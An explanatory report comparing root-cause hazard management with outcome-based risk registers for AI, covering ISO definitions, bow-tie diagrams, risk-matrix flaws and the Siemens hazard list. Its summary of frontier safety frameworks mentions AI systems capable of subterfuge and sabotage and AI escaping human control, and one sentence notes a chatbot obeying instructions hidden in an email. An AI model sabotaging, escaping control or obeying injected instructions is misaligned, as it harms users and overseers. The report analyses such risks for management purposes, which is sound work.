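# Managing AI Risk by Root Cause or by Outcome: Hazard Analysis and Risk Registers Compared

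## Causes, hazards, harms and risk registers

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could do damage, judging how likely and how serious that damage is, and deciding what to do about it. An organisation that builds or uses AI can start with the harms it fears, usually by working through a risk register (a maintained list with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and safeguards for each entry). Or it can start with the causes, looking for faults in the data, the design and the development process and repairing them before they do harm. An organisation can do both, but the two approaches developed in different professions, and people who favour one often use the other's terms in a different sense.

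### A detector that misses some pedestrians

Suppose a self-driving car's neural network detects lighter-skinned pedestrians in camera images more reliably than darker-skinned ones. An outcome-based register, whose rows are harms or harmful events, gets a row such as "unequal detection of pedestrians". Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, use the same case to argue for examining the causes of such an outcome, which their framework manages. They suggest that the training data may have become skewed when engineers collected the images or later prepared them. The loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training, may be a bad choice. So may the metric engineers use to judge the finished network, since a good overall detection rate can hide a poor one for a particular group.

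Schnitzer and colleagues do not test these candidate causes. The evidence behind their example comes from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which sorted pedestrians in a large American driving dataset into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and compared how well standard detectors found each. Precision was 4 to 10% higher for the lighter group. Neither the time of day nor occlusion (people half hidden behind other things) explained the gap. The labelled training images held 2,724 people from the lighter group and 789 from the darker one, so the data is a plausible cause. But Wilson and colleagues warn that "biased data" can mean several different faults: a sample that represents the population badly, features that fail to capture what matters, or a training objective that weights some errors over others. More images would help with the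 first fault but might not help with the third.

The outcome is less certain than it appears in the example. Wilson and colleagues had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians in their validation sample, so their precision figure for that group could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the gap they reported. They calculated that confirming a gap of 0.05 would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. They drew some confidence from seeing the same pattern across models and training settings and in the larger training set.

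Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on four datasets and found that the share of people missed differed by only 0.44% between skin tones, but by 20.14% between children and adults. Their skin-tone labels cover the dataset that Wilson and colleagues used, and the number of labels, 3,513, matches the earlier training set, so the two studies probably disagree more because of their detectors and measures than because of the people pictured. Other results are mixed. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a model did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections, while *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still cites a higher miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians as a known problem.

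On this evidence, a car maker's risk register should give children a separate row, ranked above the one for skin tone. The car maker should also review the suspected causes, because children appear smaller than adults in images, and their size may be the explanation rather than scarce training data.

### Harm and risk in two standards

Most of the vocabulary comes from two international standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, is written for people who draft product standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

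For the car, the hazard is a heavy moving vehicle whose brakes depend on a detector that can fail. When a woman steps into the road, she is in what Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation. The hazardous event is the car driving on because the detector has missed her, and the harm is her injury. A lower speed limit makes the injury less severe, and a safety driver with a foot over the brake improves her chances of avoiding it.

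ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known by its number, ISO 31000, covers every kind of risk that an organisation faces. Risk there is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The standard's other terms are just as broad:

- A risk source is anything that, alone or in combination, has the potential to give rise to risk.
- An event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances. It can have several causes and several consequences.
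- A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects the objectives.
- A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. It may not always have the effect its designers intended.

The two definitions of risk differ in whose loss counts. Under Guide 51, the pedestrian's injury counts in itself. Under ISO 31000, it counts through its effect on the company's objectives, so a company whose objectives mention revenue but not safety could record the injury only as a possible lawsuit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow the sequence of steps in ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they are mainly concerned with protecting human life and physical integrity. From here on, this report also uses "risk" to mean the probability and severity of harm.

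The definition of "harm", though, needs to be wider than the one in Guide 51. A hiring tool that rejects women because they are women causes no physical injury or property damage. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines its AI terms in *Name it to tame it* and counts violations of human rights and breaches of labour and intellectual property law among AI harms. Below, "harm" also includes damage to rights.

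### Four meanings of "hazard"

Guide 51 defines a hazard loosely, and other writers have made the definition more specific in different ways. Schnitzer and colleagues find it too abstract for AI, so they define an "AI hazard" as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended function. Their list of 24 includes incorrect data labels, data poisoning and insufficient documentation.

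STPA follows nearly the opposite rule. It is a method of safety analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and missing feedback between the parts of a system. In the *STPA Handbook*, John Thomas defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Examples are two aircraft flying too close together and a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material. The wind may carry the material towards a city or away from one, but engineers can control only the release. Thomas lists confusing hazards with their causes as a common mistake, and his examples of causes include brake failure and a distracted operator. By that rule, most of the items on the Siemens list are causes rather than hazards.

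For the OECD a hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and an incident is one that has led to harm. The word stretches a long way in practice. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents and hazards, and its AI-generated label for *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* was "hazard", although the story forecast trouble from companies' AI agents and reported no particular event. (The monitor's labels are not official OECD views.)

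Here is the same car under each definition:

| Source | What a hazard is | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Guide 51, ISO/IEC | A potential source of harm | A moving car that depends on a fallible detector |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | An underlying cause of failure | Skewed training data |
| *STPA Handbook* | A system state that leads to loss in the worst conditions | The car is too close to a person to stop |
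| OECD, *Name it to tame it* | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | The detector misses a person, who jumps clear |

From here on, this report uses "hazard" in the Guide 51 sense, except when giving a source's own sense. It calls the Siemens "AI hazard" a root cause, meaning a fault in data, design or process whose removal would prevent a failure or make it less likely. Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to distinguish the two. They read the standards as defining a hazard as a risk source with an inherent capacity to do harm, such as high voltage. Poor data quality is also a risk source, but it lacks that capacity and creates risk only through the system that uses the data. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary for the field, is compatible with this reading, since it notes that a hazard can be a risk source.

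The difference matters when choosing a remedy. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. This ranking partly supports removing root causes, but an engineer can also reduce a hazard without changing its root cause. For example, a shuttle bus that never exceeds walking pace can do far less damage than a car, even if its detector was trained on the same skewed images.

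### The bow-tie

The bow-tie diagram, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the risk assessment techniques in the international standard IEC 31010, shows all these terms together. The knot in the middle is a hazardous event. A line runs into the knot from each cause on the left, and another runs out to each consequence on the right. Controls sit across these lines. Those on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right stop it from causing harm or limit how bad the harm is.

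For the car, the knot is "the detector fails to register a person in the car's path". The causes on the left are skewed training data, a badly chosen loss function, a misleading metric, and ordinary difficulties such as darkness. The gates on that side might be a wider collection of images, or a rule that engineers must check a detector's miss rate for each group before it ships. The lines on the right lead to a collision, a late swerve into another car, a lawsuit, or a loss of public trust. A radar that triggers the brakes by itself belongs on the right because it acts after the camera has missed the person.

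Analysts have to use judgement in choosing which event to put at the knot of a bow-tie diagram. IADC Lexicon's *Hazardous Event*, a drilling industry glossary entry, gives a release of gas and a fire as examples, and notes that some hazardous events are consequences of others. An analyst could therefore put the gas release at the knot, with the fire among its consequences, or put the fire there, with the release among its causes.

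People who keep an outcome-based register start at the right-hand end of the bow-tie, with harms such as a struck pedestrian or a discrimination claim, and work leftward to find controls, sometimes only as far as the knot. People who manage by root cause start at the left and follow each fault towards the harms it might produce. "Unequal detection of pedestrians" is close to the middle, which is partly why it is a convenient example for both approaches. The approaches differ in where people start looking and what they have recorded by the time they stop, but either can use the other's remedies. For example, a register may list new training data as the control for a harm.

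An event can have several causes and several consequences, so an organisation needs many bow-ties, and these share parts. For example, the same skewed set of images could affect both the car's pedestrian detector and a parking camera. A root-cause list would include the image set once, whereas a register might list its effects in several rows, under different owners, without showing that they share a cause.

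### Where the two habits come from

The practice of managing risk by root cause comes from engineering. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from the ways each part can fail to the effects on the whole. Missile and space programmes took up the method in the 1960s and added the fault tree, which works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Leveson (2013) writes in *What is STPA?* that these older techniques are rooted in reliability theory and were designed to prevent accidents in which a component fails. That purpose leaves out accidents with other causes, such as a skewed dataset.

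Risk registers come from project and corporate management. Project managers listed what might delay a project or put it over budget, and companies extended the practice to anything that threatened their objectives. Registers still reflect that origin, most clearly in the column that assigns each risk an owner. Ziosi and colleagues describe the register as the usual end product of risk identification. They also want it to document the assumptions and methods behind the entries, and the changes to them over time.

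The standards bodies have kept the two traditions in separate documents. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) offers general terms for risk management and refers readers with safety questions to Guide 51. An AI company today inherits both sets of terms, so its safety engineers and risk officers may misunderstand each other even when both use "hazard" and "risk" correctly.

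Whether to start from causes or from harms depends on three questions that agreed definitions don't answer. The first is which approach helps people discover more of the dangers, and whether either would have led them to check the detector on children. The second is whether engineers can identify a root cause in order to remove it, since several different faults could produce the same gap in detection. The third is which approach prevents more harm. Better training data might save more or fewer pedestrians than a second sensor and a lower speed.

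## The case for listing outcomes

Supporters of outcome-based registers start with harms because harm is what people want to avoid, whatever fault causes it. Whether the register helps depends on which harms the team lists and how it scores them.

### How a team fills in a row

The team first gathers candidate harms, which Ziosi and colleagues say can come from existing taxonomies and repositories or from experts and other stakeholders. Incident databases can add real cases, but many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that drew public attention over the most common or most damaging ones.

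The team then estimates each harm's likelihood and severity, often on scales from 1 to 5, and multiplies them. It does this once for inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and again for residual risk, the risk that remains with the controls in place. The difference between the two scores is the team's estimate of how much the controls reduce the risk. Each row also needs an owner, a named person with enough authority to pay for the controls or stop the system. The team also sets a review date for each row and lists events that would trigger an earlier review.

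Here is a complete row for an invented company whose chatbot answers customers' questions about their orders:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The chatbot reveals one customer's personal data to another person |
| People harmed | Customers whose addresses or payment details leak |
| Inherent likelihood | 4 of 5 (several leaks a year) |
| Inherent severity | 4 of 5 (hundreds of customers exposed to fraud) |
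| Inherent score | 16 of 25, high |
| Controls | The chatbot can open only the record of the customer who has logged in; a filter blocks addresses and card numbers in its answers; staff can switch it off within 15 minutes |
| Residual likelihood and severity | 2 and 3 |
| Residual score | 6 of 25, medium |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Decision | Accept until the next review |
| Review | Every three months, and after any leak or change of model |

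The severity drops from 4 to 3 because staff can stop a leak before it reaches many customers. The row leaves out why the chatbot might leak data. The model may have memorised addresses during training, or it may have looked up the wrong customer's record. Restricting the records it can open doesn't stop it from revealing memorised addresses, but the filter can catch both kinds of leak.

A likelihood score of 4 in a risk register is usually somebody's judgement. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, shows how a test can support it. It uses published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. Testers put email addresses in the text given to the model and counted how often it revealed them. With no examples of disclosure, the model revealed none. After one example it revealed them in 51% of trials, and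 after three examples in 84%. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model by the worst, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. The average rate, 45%, would hide how sharply disclosure rose after one example.

Eticas is stricter about data that a model memorised in training. Its top severity level starts at a 30% leak rate for memorised data and at 60% for data that a user typed in, because that user is somewhat aware of the exposure. But "severity" here measures how badly a model fails a test. A leak rate is closer to probability in Guide 51's sense, and it applies only to the attack that the testers tried. The chatbot company would still have to estimate how often people attempt such an attack and how much a leak harms the victim.

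### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Instead of starting from scratch, a team can borrow entries from the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched research databases for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts with software that used their decisions to choose which records to show them next. This search, citation tracking and experts' suggestions produced 43 documents, and later recommendations added 31.

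From these 74 documents the team copied out 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk, keeping close to the original wording. The frameworks overlap, so the total counts entries and not separate dangers. The team then took two published taxonomies, tried to fit the entries into them, and revised the categories until they worked. One of the results, the domain taxonomy, sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm:

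| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
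| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Increased inequality and worse jobs |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

The other result, the causal taxonomy, classifies risks by who or what causes them, whether they are intentional, and when they arise. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the entries to AI systems and 38% to people. (They also give the second figure as 37%, which fits better with the 21% they attribute to both or found ambiguous.) Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and the rest have no stated intent. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, 13% arise before it, and 25% span both periods or have no stated time.

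These shares reflect what 74 documents cover, not how often each kind of harm happens. The repository has no data on likelihood, severity or how risks interact. A single reviewer coded each entry, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether others would code it the same way.

"Causal" also means something much broader here than it does to an engineer looking for a root cause. Skewed images and a badly chosen loss function, two of the suspected faults in the pedestrian detector, need different repairs, but a coder would probably label both "human, unintentional, before deployment". A coder who focused on the moment when the car fails to detect somebody might choose "AI, unintentional, after deployment" instead, which would be no more useful to the engineer. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, without investigating any failures. A manager can use their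 categories to see that a register has no rows about the development phase, but not to work out what to fix.

### How frontier developers use severe outcomes

Companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks with far fewer entries. These concentrate on a handful of severe outcomes and attach a capability threshold to each, meaning a level of ability at which a model could contribute to the harm unless the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four:

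- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- An organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.
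- A model can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards beside its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks that pausing while others carried on could leave the world less safe.

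Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks from AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then define a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to follow them. In April 2026 Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. Staff run early-warning tests to see how close a model is to each level. If it reaches a critical level, they apply safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before external release. This procedure resembles the two scores in a risk register, the first for inherent risk and the second for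 residual risk.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, High and Critical. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already revising its rules by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

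A capability threshold describes one of several conditions for a hazardous event, not an outcome or a root cause. On a bow-tie diagram, it would sit to the left of the knot. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk, although risk also depends on who wants to do harm and what defences they face. They add that these thresholds are a poor fit for harms that performance tests can't reveal, such as damage to people's fundamental rights.

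Ziosi and colleagues also find that many company frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave. The frameworks treat risks from deployment context and affordances less systematically. Affordances are the actions that a model's setting makes possible through tools, accounts or permissions. For example, a model is more dangerous if it has a company's passwords. The finding is based on 2025 frameworks, and newer versions partly address the problem. Google now says it considers affordances when identifying risks, and it lists limits on them as a possible safeguard. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends directly on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. But a gap remains, since Google says only that its assessment of residual risk "could" take the scope of a deployment into account.

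### What outcomes offer that causes don't

How severe a fault is depends on the harm it could cause. The same mislabelled photographs might spoil a holiday album or lead a self-driving car to fail to detect a child, and an engineer who looks only at the labels can't tell which repair is more urgent. To rank faults, the engineer has to ask what harm each could do, which is the first step in a risk register.

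Other industries set their safety limits in terms of outcomes for much the same reason. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. None of these limits depends on which part fails, so if an engineer discovers a new way for a wing to break, the aircraft still has to meet the same limit.

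Outcome categories also tend to outlast the technology they were written for. The MIT domain taxonomy began as a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks, and all six of its original areas survive in recognisable form. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows similar continuity. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were already the focus of the company's planned safeguards in October 2024. It has since added a threshold for state weapons programmes, in March 2025, and revised the one for novel weapons, in May 2026, but the feared outcome is the same. A list with lasting categories can still be incomplete, however. Slattery and colleagues had to add a seventh domain for AI safety failures, which covers many of the risks that now worry developers most.

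A control can work even when nobody knows the cause of the risk. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers can switch the classifiers on without knowing where the main model learned its chemistry. But they need evidence that the classifiers work, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI controls are too new to have a record in real use. The residual score is therefore often the least reliable number in a risk register.

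Boards and regulators can compare lists of outcomes without understanding each company's engineering, and this is the argument that matters most to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies, starting with their capability thresholds. Such a comparison shows, for example, that Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

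The names of harms are easier to compare this way than their size. Anthropic's "catastrophic" risks include existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, whereas OpenAI's "severe" harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A board that compared only the headings could conclude that one company was more cautious when the two had only defined their terms differently.

### Do the scores put risks in the right order?

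Severity can set priorities only if the scoring ranks risks correctly. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity whose cells carry ratings such as low, medium and high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

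A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Probability and consequence each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. It rates a risk high if both numbers are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Expected loss is probability multiplied by consequence.

| | Probability | Consequence | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | Medium |
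| Risk B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Low |

Risk B has about seven times the expected loss of risk A but gets the lower rating. Risk A's probability is just above the threshold, and the matrix doesn't record how far its consequence falls below the other threshold. A manager who worked down from the top of the register would spend money on the smaller risk first.

Adding cells does not fix the problem. Suppose the team divides each scale into five equal bands, numbers them 1 to 5 and multiplies the two band numbers. Risk A now scores 3 and risk B scores 9, which is the right order. But a risk at (0.81, 0.01) scores 5 and one at (0.39, 0.39) scores 4, although the second risk's expected loss is nearly nineteen times as large.

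Cox found that the errors are worst when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare. A matrix can then do worse than ranking at random. Many AI registers probably fit this pattern. A chatbot makes small factual mistakes every day, while a mass-casualty attack planned with its help would be extremely rare.

Defenders of the matrix reply that its purpose is to get people from different departments to discuss the same risks and agree on which need attention first, not to calculate expected loss. They say a sensible team doesn't treat neighbouring ratings as a precise ranking. They also point out that Cox's comparison assumes known probabilities. Nobody can say whether the yearly chance of a new kind of AI accident is 0.45 or 0.55, so a formula that depends on such numbers may offer only false precision.

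Better design can also limit the errors. Suppose each band covers a tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 people harmed, and the team adds each risk's likelihood and severity band numbers. A risk that scores one point more than another could still have a smaller expected loss, but by no more than a factor of ten. If the scores differ by two points or more, the order is always right. This holds only if the lowest and highest bands also have limits and the estimates are in the correct bands.

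The defence justifies using scores for a first sorting of risks, and Cox himself recommended caution and a clear account of the judgements behind each rating rather than a ban. It doesn't justify dividing a safety budget by score. The chatbot company can reasonably use its score of 16 to decide that data leaks need attention this month. To choose between the output filter and a different safeguard, it should estimate how many leaks each would prevent. Extreme harms need separate treatment because a low likelihood score can push them down the list. The frontier frameworks avoid this by selecting outcomes for their severity before anyone estimates their probability.

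### Lists that mix harms with their causes

Scoring also requires the rows to be the same kind of thing, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that they often aren't. They write that a typical catalogue puts "dataset bias" (a mechanism) next to "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause). An auditor needs to know which of these to measure, which to probe and which to recommend changing.

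The MIT domain taxonomy has the same mixture. The web page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* lists "environmental harm" in the same domain as "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics". A race between developers causes harm indirectly, by making them more likely to release unsafe systems, and the harms those systems cause belong in other domains. If a company copied all the subdomains into its register as rows, it would count some harms twice, once under their own names and again under the conditions that make them more likely. It would also struggle to give "governance failure" a severity score, because the severity depends on what goes wrong as a result.

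Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose listing only harms as risks and recording the ways each harm surfaces in a separate field. For unequal outcomes between protected groups, that field includes poorer service for some groups and designs that exclude people with disabilities. Their own taxonomy doesn't fully follow this rule, since its top-level categories include "Governance" and "Organisational Readiness", and a shortage of skills or leadership is a condition that leads to harm.

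The reply to this complaint is that a catalogue is only a starting point. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and building them into whatever risk process an organisation already has. A mixed list does little damage there and may help, because "competitive dynamics" can remind a team of a danger that a list of injuries would not. The team still has to turn the reminder into rows it can score. At the chatbot company, "competitive dynamics" might become "we release an update before the leak tests finish, and customers' data gets out". The register already includes the data leak, but the team can record the rushed release, which is a cause, only if the register has a field for causes.

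## The case for managing root causes

AI Hazard Management, a framework that Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich published in 2023, uses a list in which each entry is a root cause. A team works through the 24 root causes while it is still developing the system and fixes the ones that matter. The framework is modelled on machine safety, where an EU directive lists the hazards of machinery. Willers and colleagues had already listed some weaknesses of AI perception systems in 2020, and the 2023 framework added a longer list and a procedure for working through it.

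### Why testing is not enough

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so a tester can check the software against them. A neural network instead has parameters set by training, and people usually can't read rules off them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), the successor to the 2023 paper, uses "semantic gap" for the difference between what a system should do and what its developers have managed to specify. It attributes the gap to these learned parameters and to surroundings too varied to describe fully. Covering such surroundings by testing would take an impractical number of samples, so the paper proposes that developers find the known weaknesses of AI and show that they have dealt with each one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) agrees that testing alone is insufficient.

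From January 2022 to March 2025, a German research project called safe.trAIn, with Siemens among its partners, studied how to argue that a driverless regional train is safe when neural networks monitor the track. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, gives the target as a failure rate of at most 1% when the train needs obstacle detection. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, the detector would have to detect the obstacle in 299 independent encounters without a miss. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so one train would need about three centuries to complete the test.

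A fleet of 300 trains could collect the encounters in a year or two, with the detector running in the background while humans drive. But the test would have to start again if the network were retrained, and the result would hold only for conditions like those during the test. The train's designers worry about six kinds of difficulty, including bad weather, poor light and dirt on the lens. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and testing all of them to the same standard would require 19,136 encounters without a miss.

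So testing alone is not enough, but this doesn't show that removing known faults makes up for its limits. Schnitzer and colleagues concede that their 2024 method doesn't estimate how likely a system is to cause harm. They claim only that it strengthens confidence in the safety argument.

### When, how and where to act

Each cause on the 2023 list has three labels, which the authors call axes:

| Axis | Possible values | What it decides |
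|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stage | Scoping; data collection and preparation; modelling; evaluation and deployment; monitoring and maintenance | When to deal with the cause |
| Mode | Technical, socio-technical or procedural | How to test for it and treat it |
| Level | AI system (the software) or AI application (the software with its hardware and surroundings) | Who has to act |

The stage at which engineers find a fault matters because faults spread to later stages. If engineers find a batch of wrong labels before training, they can correct the labels. If they find it after deployment, they also have to retrain the network, test it again and replace it in every vehicle.

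The mode is the most useful of the three labels in practice. Overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, is technical. Engineers can measure it by comparing performance on the two, and software can do much of this. Discrimination in the data is socio-technical, because metrics exist but people have to decide which differences between groups are unfair. A developer's poor choice of model is procedural. No metric detects it, so the developer has to write down the reasons for the choice and a second person has to check them.

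Of the 24 causes, 11 are technical, 3 are socio-technical and 10 are procedural. The test for the procedural causes is usually whether a colleague finds the written reasons convincing, but a colleague who shares the developer's assumptions may approve the same mistake.

The level label separates the causes less well, since 19 of the 24 are at the level of the AI system, where the developer is mainly responsible. The other five need a wider group that includes experts in the field of use. A follow-up paper, *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner), maps the causes in more detail. An assessor draws the system's surroundings, its working parts and the way its models learn, then attaches each cause to the part where it arises. The surroundings are included because they change the risk. For example, doors along the edge of a station platform make it much less likely that a train will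 hit someone, whatever is wrong with the train's detector. A fault in one part of the system may also need a repair in another.

### What is on the list

The table groups eleven of the 24 causes by whether the fault is in the data, the design or the process. This grouping is looser than the paper's own axes.

| Group | Root cause | Mode | How it leads to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Incorrect labels | Technical | The network learns wrong answers as if they were right |
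| Data | Insufficient representation | Technical | Rare situations are missing from the training data |
| Data | Problems of synthetic data | Technical | Simulated images differ from real ones in ways that affect the network |
| Data | Data drift | Technical | Inputs change after deployment and performance falls |
| Design | Inappropriate degree of automation | Procedural | The system acts alone where a person should decide |
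| Design | Inadequate performance requirements | Procedural | The chosen metric doesn't measure what the system is for |
| Design | Poor model design choices | Procedural | The developer picks an unsuitable model or settings |
| Design | Lack of explainability | Socio-technical | Developers can't see faults in the model or its data |
| Process | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | Procedural | Nobody has properly stated the conditions in which the system should work, so testers can't cover them |
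| Process | Inappropriate data splitting | Procedural | Developers train on the test data, so the test no longer shows how the system handles new cases |
| Process | Insufficient documentation | Procedural | Auditors can't reconstruct what the developers did |

The list covers all three suspected causes in the pedestrian example. Skewed images come under insufficient representation, or under a separate entry for discriminatory bias. The loss function is a design choice, and the misleading metric is a fault in the performance requirements. A developer who went through the list would have to consider all three.

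Some of the other entries are closer to symptoms than to causes. "Unreliability in corner cases" and "lack of robustness" describe how a network misbehaves, and the reason may well be another item on the same list, such as missing data. An engineer can't remove a lack of robustness directly and has to change the data or the training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the reverse complaint about catalogues of harms, where causes are mixed in with the outcomes. Mixing the two matters less for a checklist, but a team that measured progress by closed entries would count some repairs twice.

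Schnitzer and colleagues also compiled the list around one industrial project, and they say that it mainly covers deep neural networks. It would only partly help the company whose chatbot answers customers' questions. An entry on privacy would lead the developers to look for personal data in the training set, where they might find the addresses that the chatbot memorised. No entry covers a chatbot that invents a refund policy or obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. Schnitzer and colleagues mention hallucination in the follow-up as a risk of systems that generate content, but the 24 causes don't include it. The company would have to add its own rows, so the approach would depend on how well its staff can foresee new kinds of fault.

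### From the list to a repair

The team repeats the procedure at every stage of the life cycle, starting with two filters. The first keeps only the causes that can arise at that stage, which leaves 11 of the 24 during data collection and preparation and 9 during modelling. Data scientists and experts in the field of use then remove the causes that don't apply to their system. They must record a reason for including or excluding each cause, so that an auditor can later challenge the decision.

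The first filter can hide a cause until late in a system's life cycle. The list places data drift only in the monitoring and maintenance stage, after the system has gone into service. Yet Schnitzer and colleagues say that developers can prepare for foreseeable changes during development, for example by retraining a model with data from a new site. A team that relied on the labels alone would discuss drift only after the best time to prepare for it had passed.

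The team then assesses each remaining technical or socio-technical cause by choosing a metric and an acceptance criterion, such as the largest drop in accuracy it will tolerate when the input is noisy. The criterion should depend on the consequences. According to the paper, a missed case can do more harm in medical diagnosis than in a tool that sorts job applications. To set the criterion, the team therefore needs the severity estimates that an outcome-based register records.

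If a cause fails its criterion, the team treats it and then has to check the other criteria again, because the treatment may make something else worse. Suppose small disturbances in the input change a network's answers. Engineers can retrain it on deliberately disturbed examples. If those are too expensive to produce, they can use regularisation, which changes the training formula to discourage such sensitivity. But regularisation can reduce overall accuracy, so a model that passed its accuracy test before the treatment may fail it afterwards.

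This continues until every criterion is met or the team concludes that one can't be. In that case, the developer must be told and must add further safeguards, such as a speed limit or a human supervisor. The documentation records each step, including failures, and the reasons for it.

### Four hours on a power grid

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the framework on a neural network for detecting high-impedance ground faults in a power grid. In such a fault, current leaks to the ground through a poor conductor, such as dry soil. These faults can start wildfires, but the current is small, and even specialists find the faults hard to identify. The network classifies voltage and current measurements as showing a fault or not. If it finds one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

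The authors simulated the framework by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions that took four hours in total. They describe the results for four causes:

- **Discriminatory bias.** They ruled it out because the data contains only voltage and current.
- **Lack of robustness.** They judged a deliberate attack on the inputs extremely unlikely, but noisy measurements a real concern. Their plan was to disturb the data, set a maximum drop in performance, and retrain the model if it did worse than that.
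- **Too little transparency for users.** A dashboard would show the operator the input that led to an alarm.
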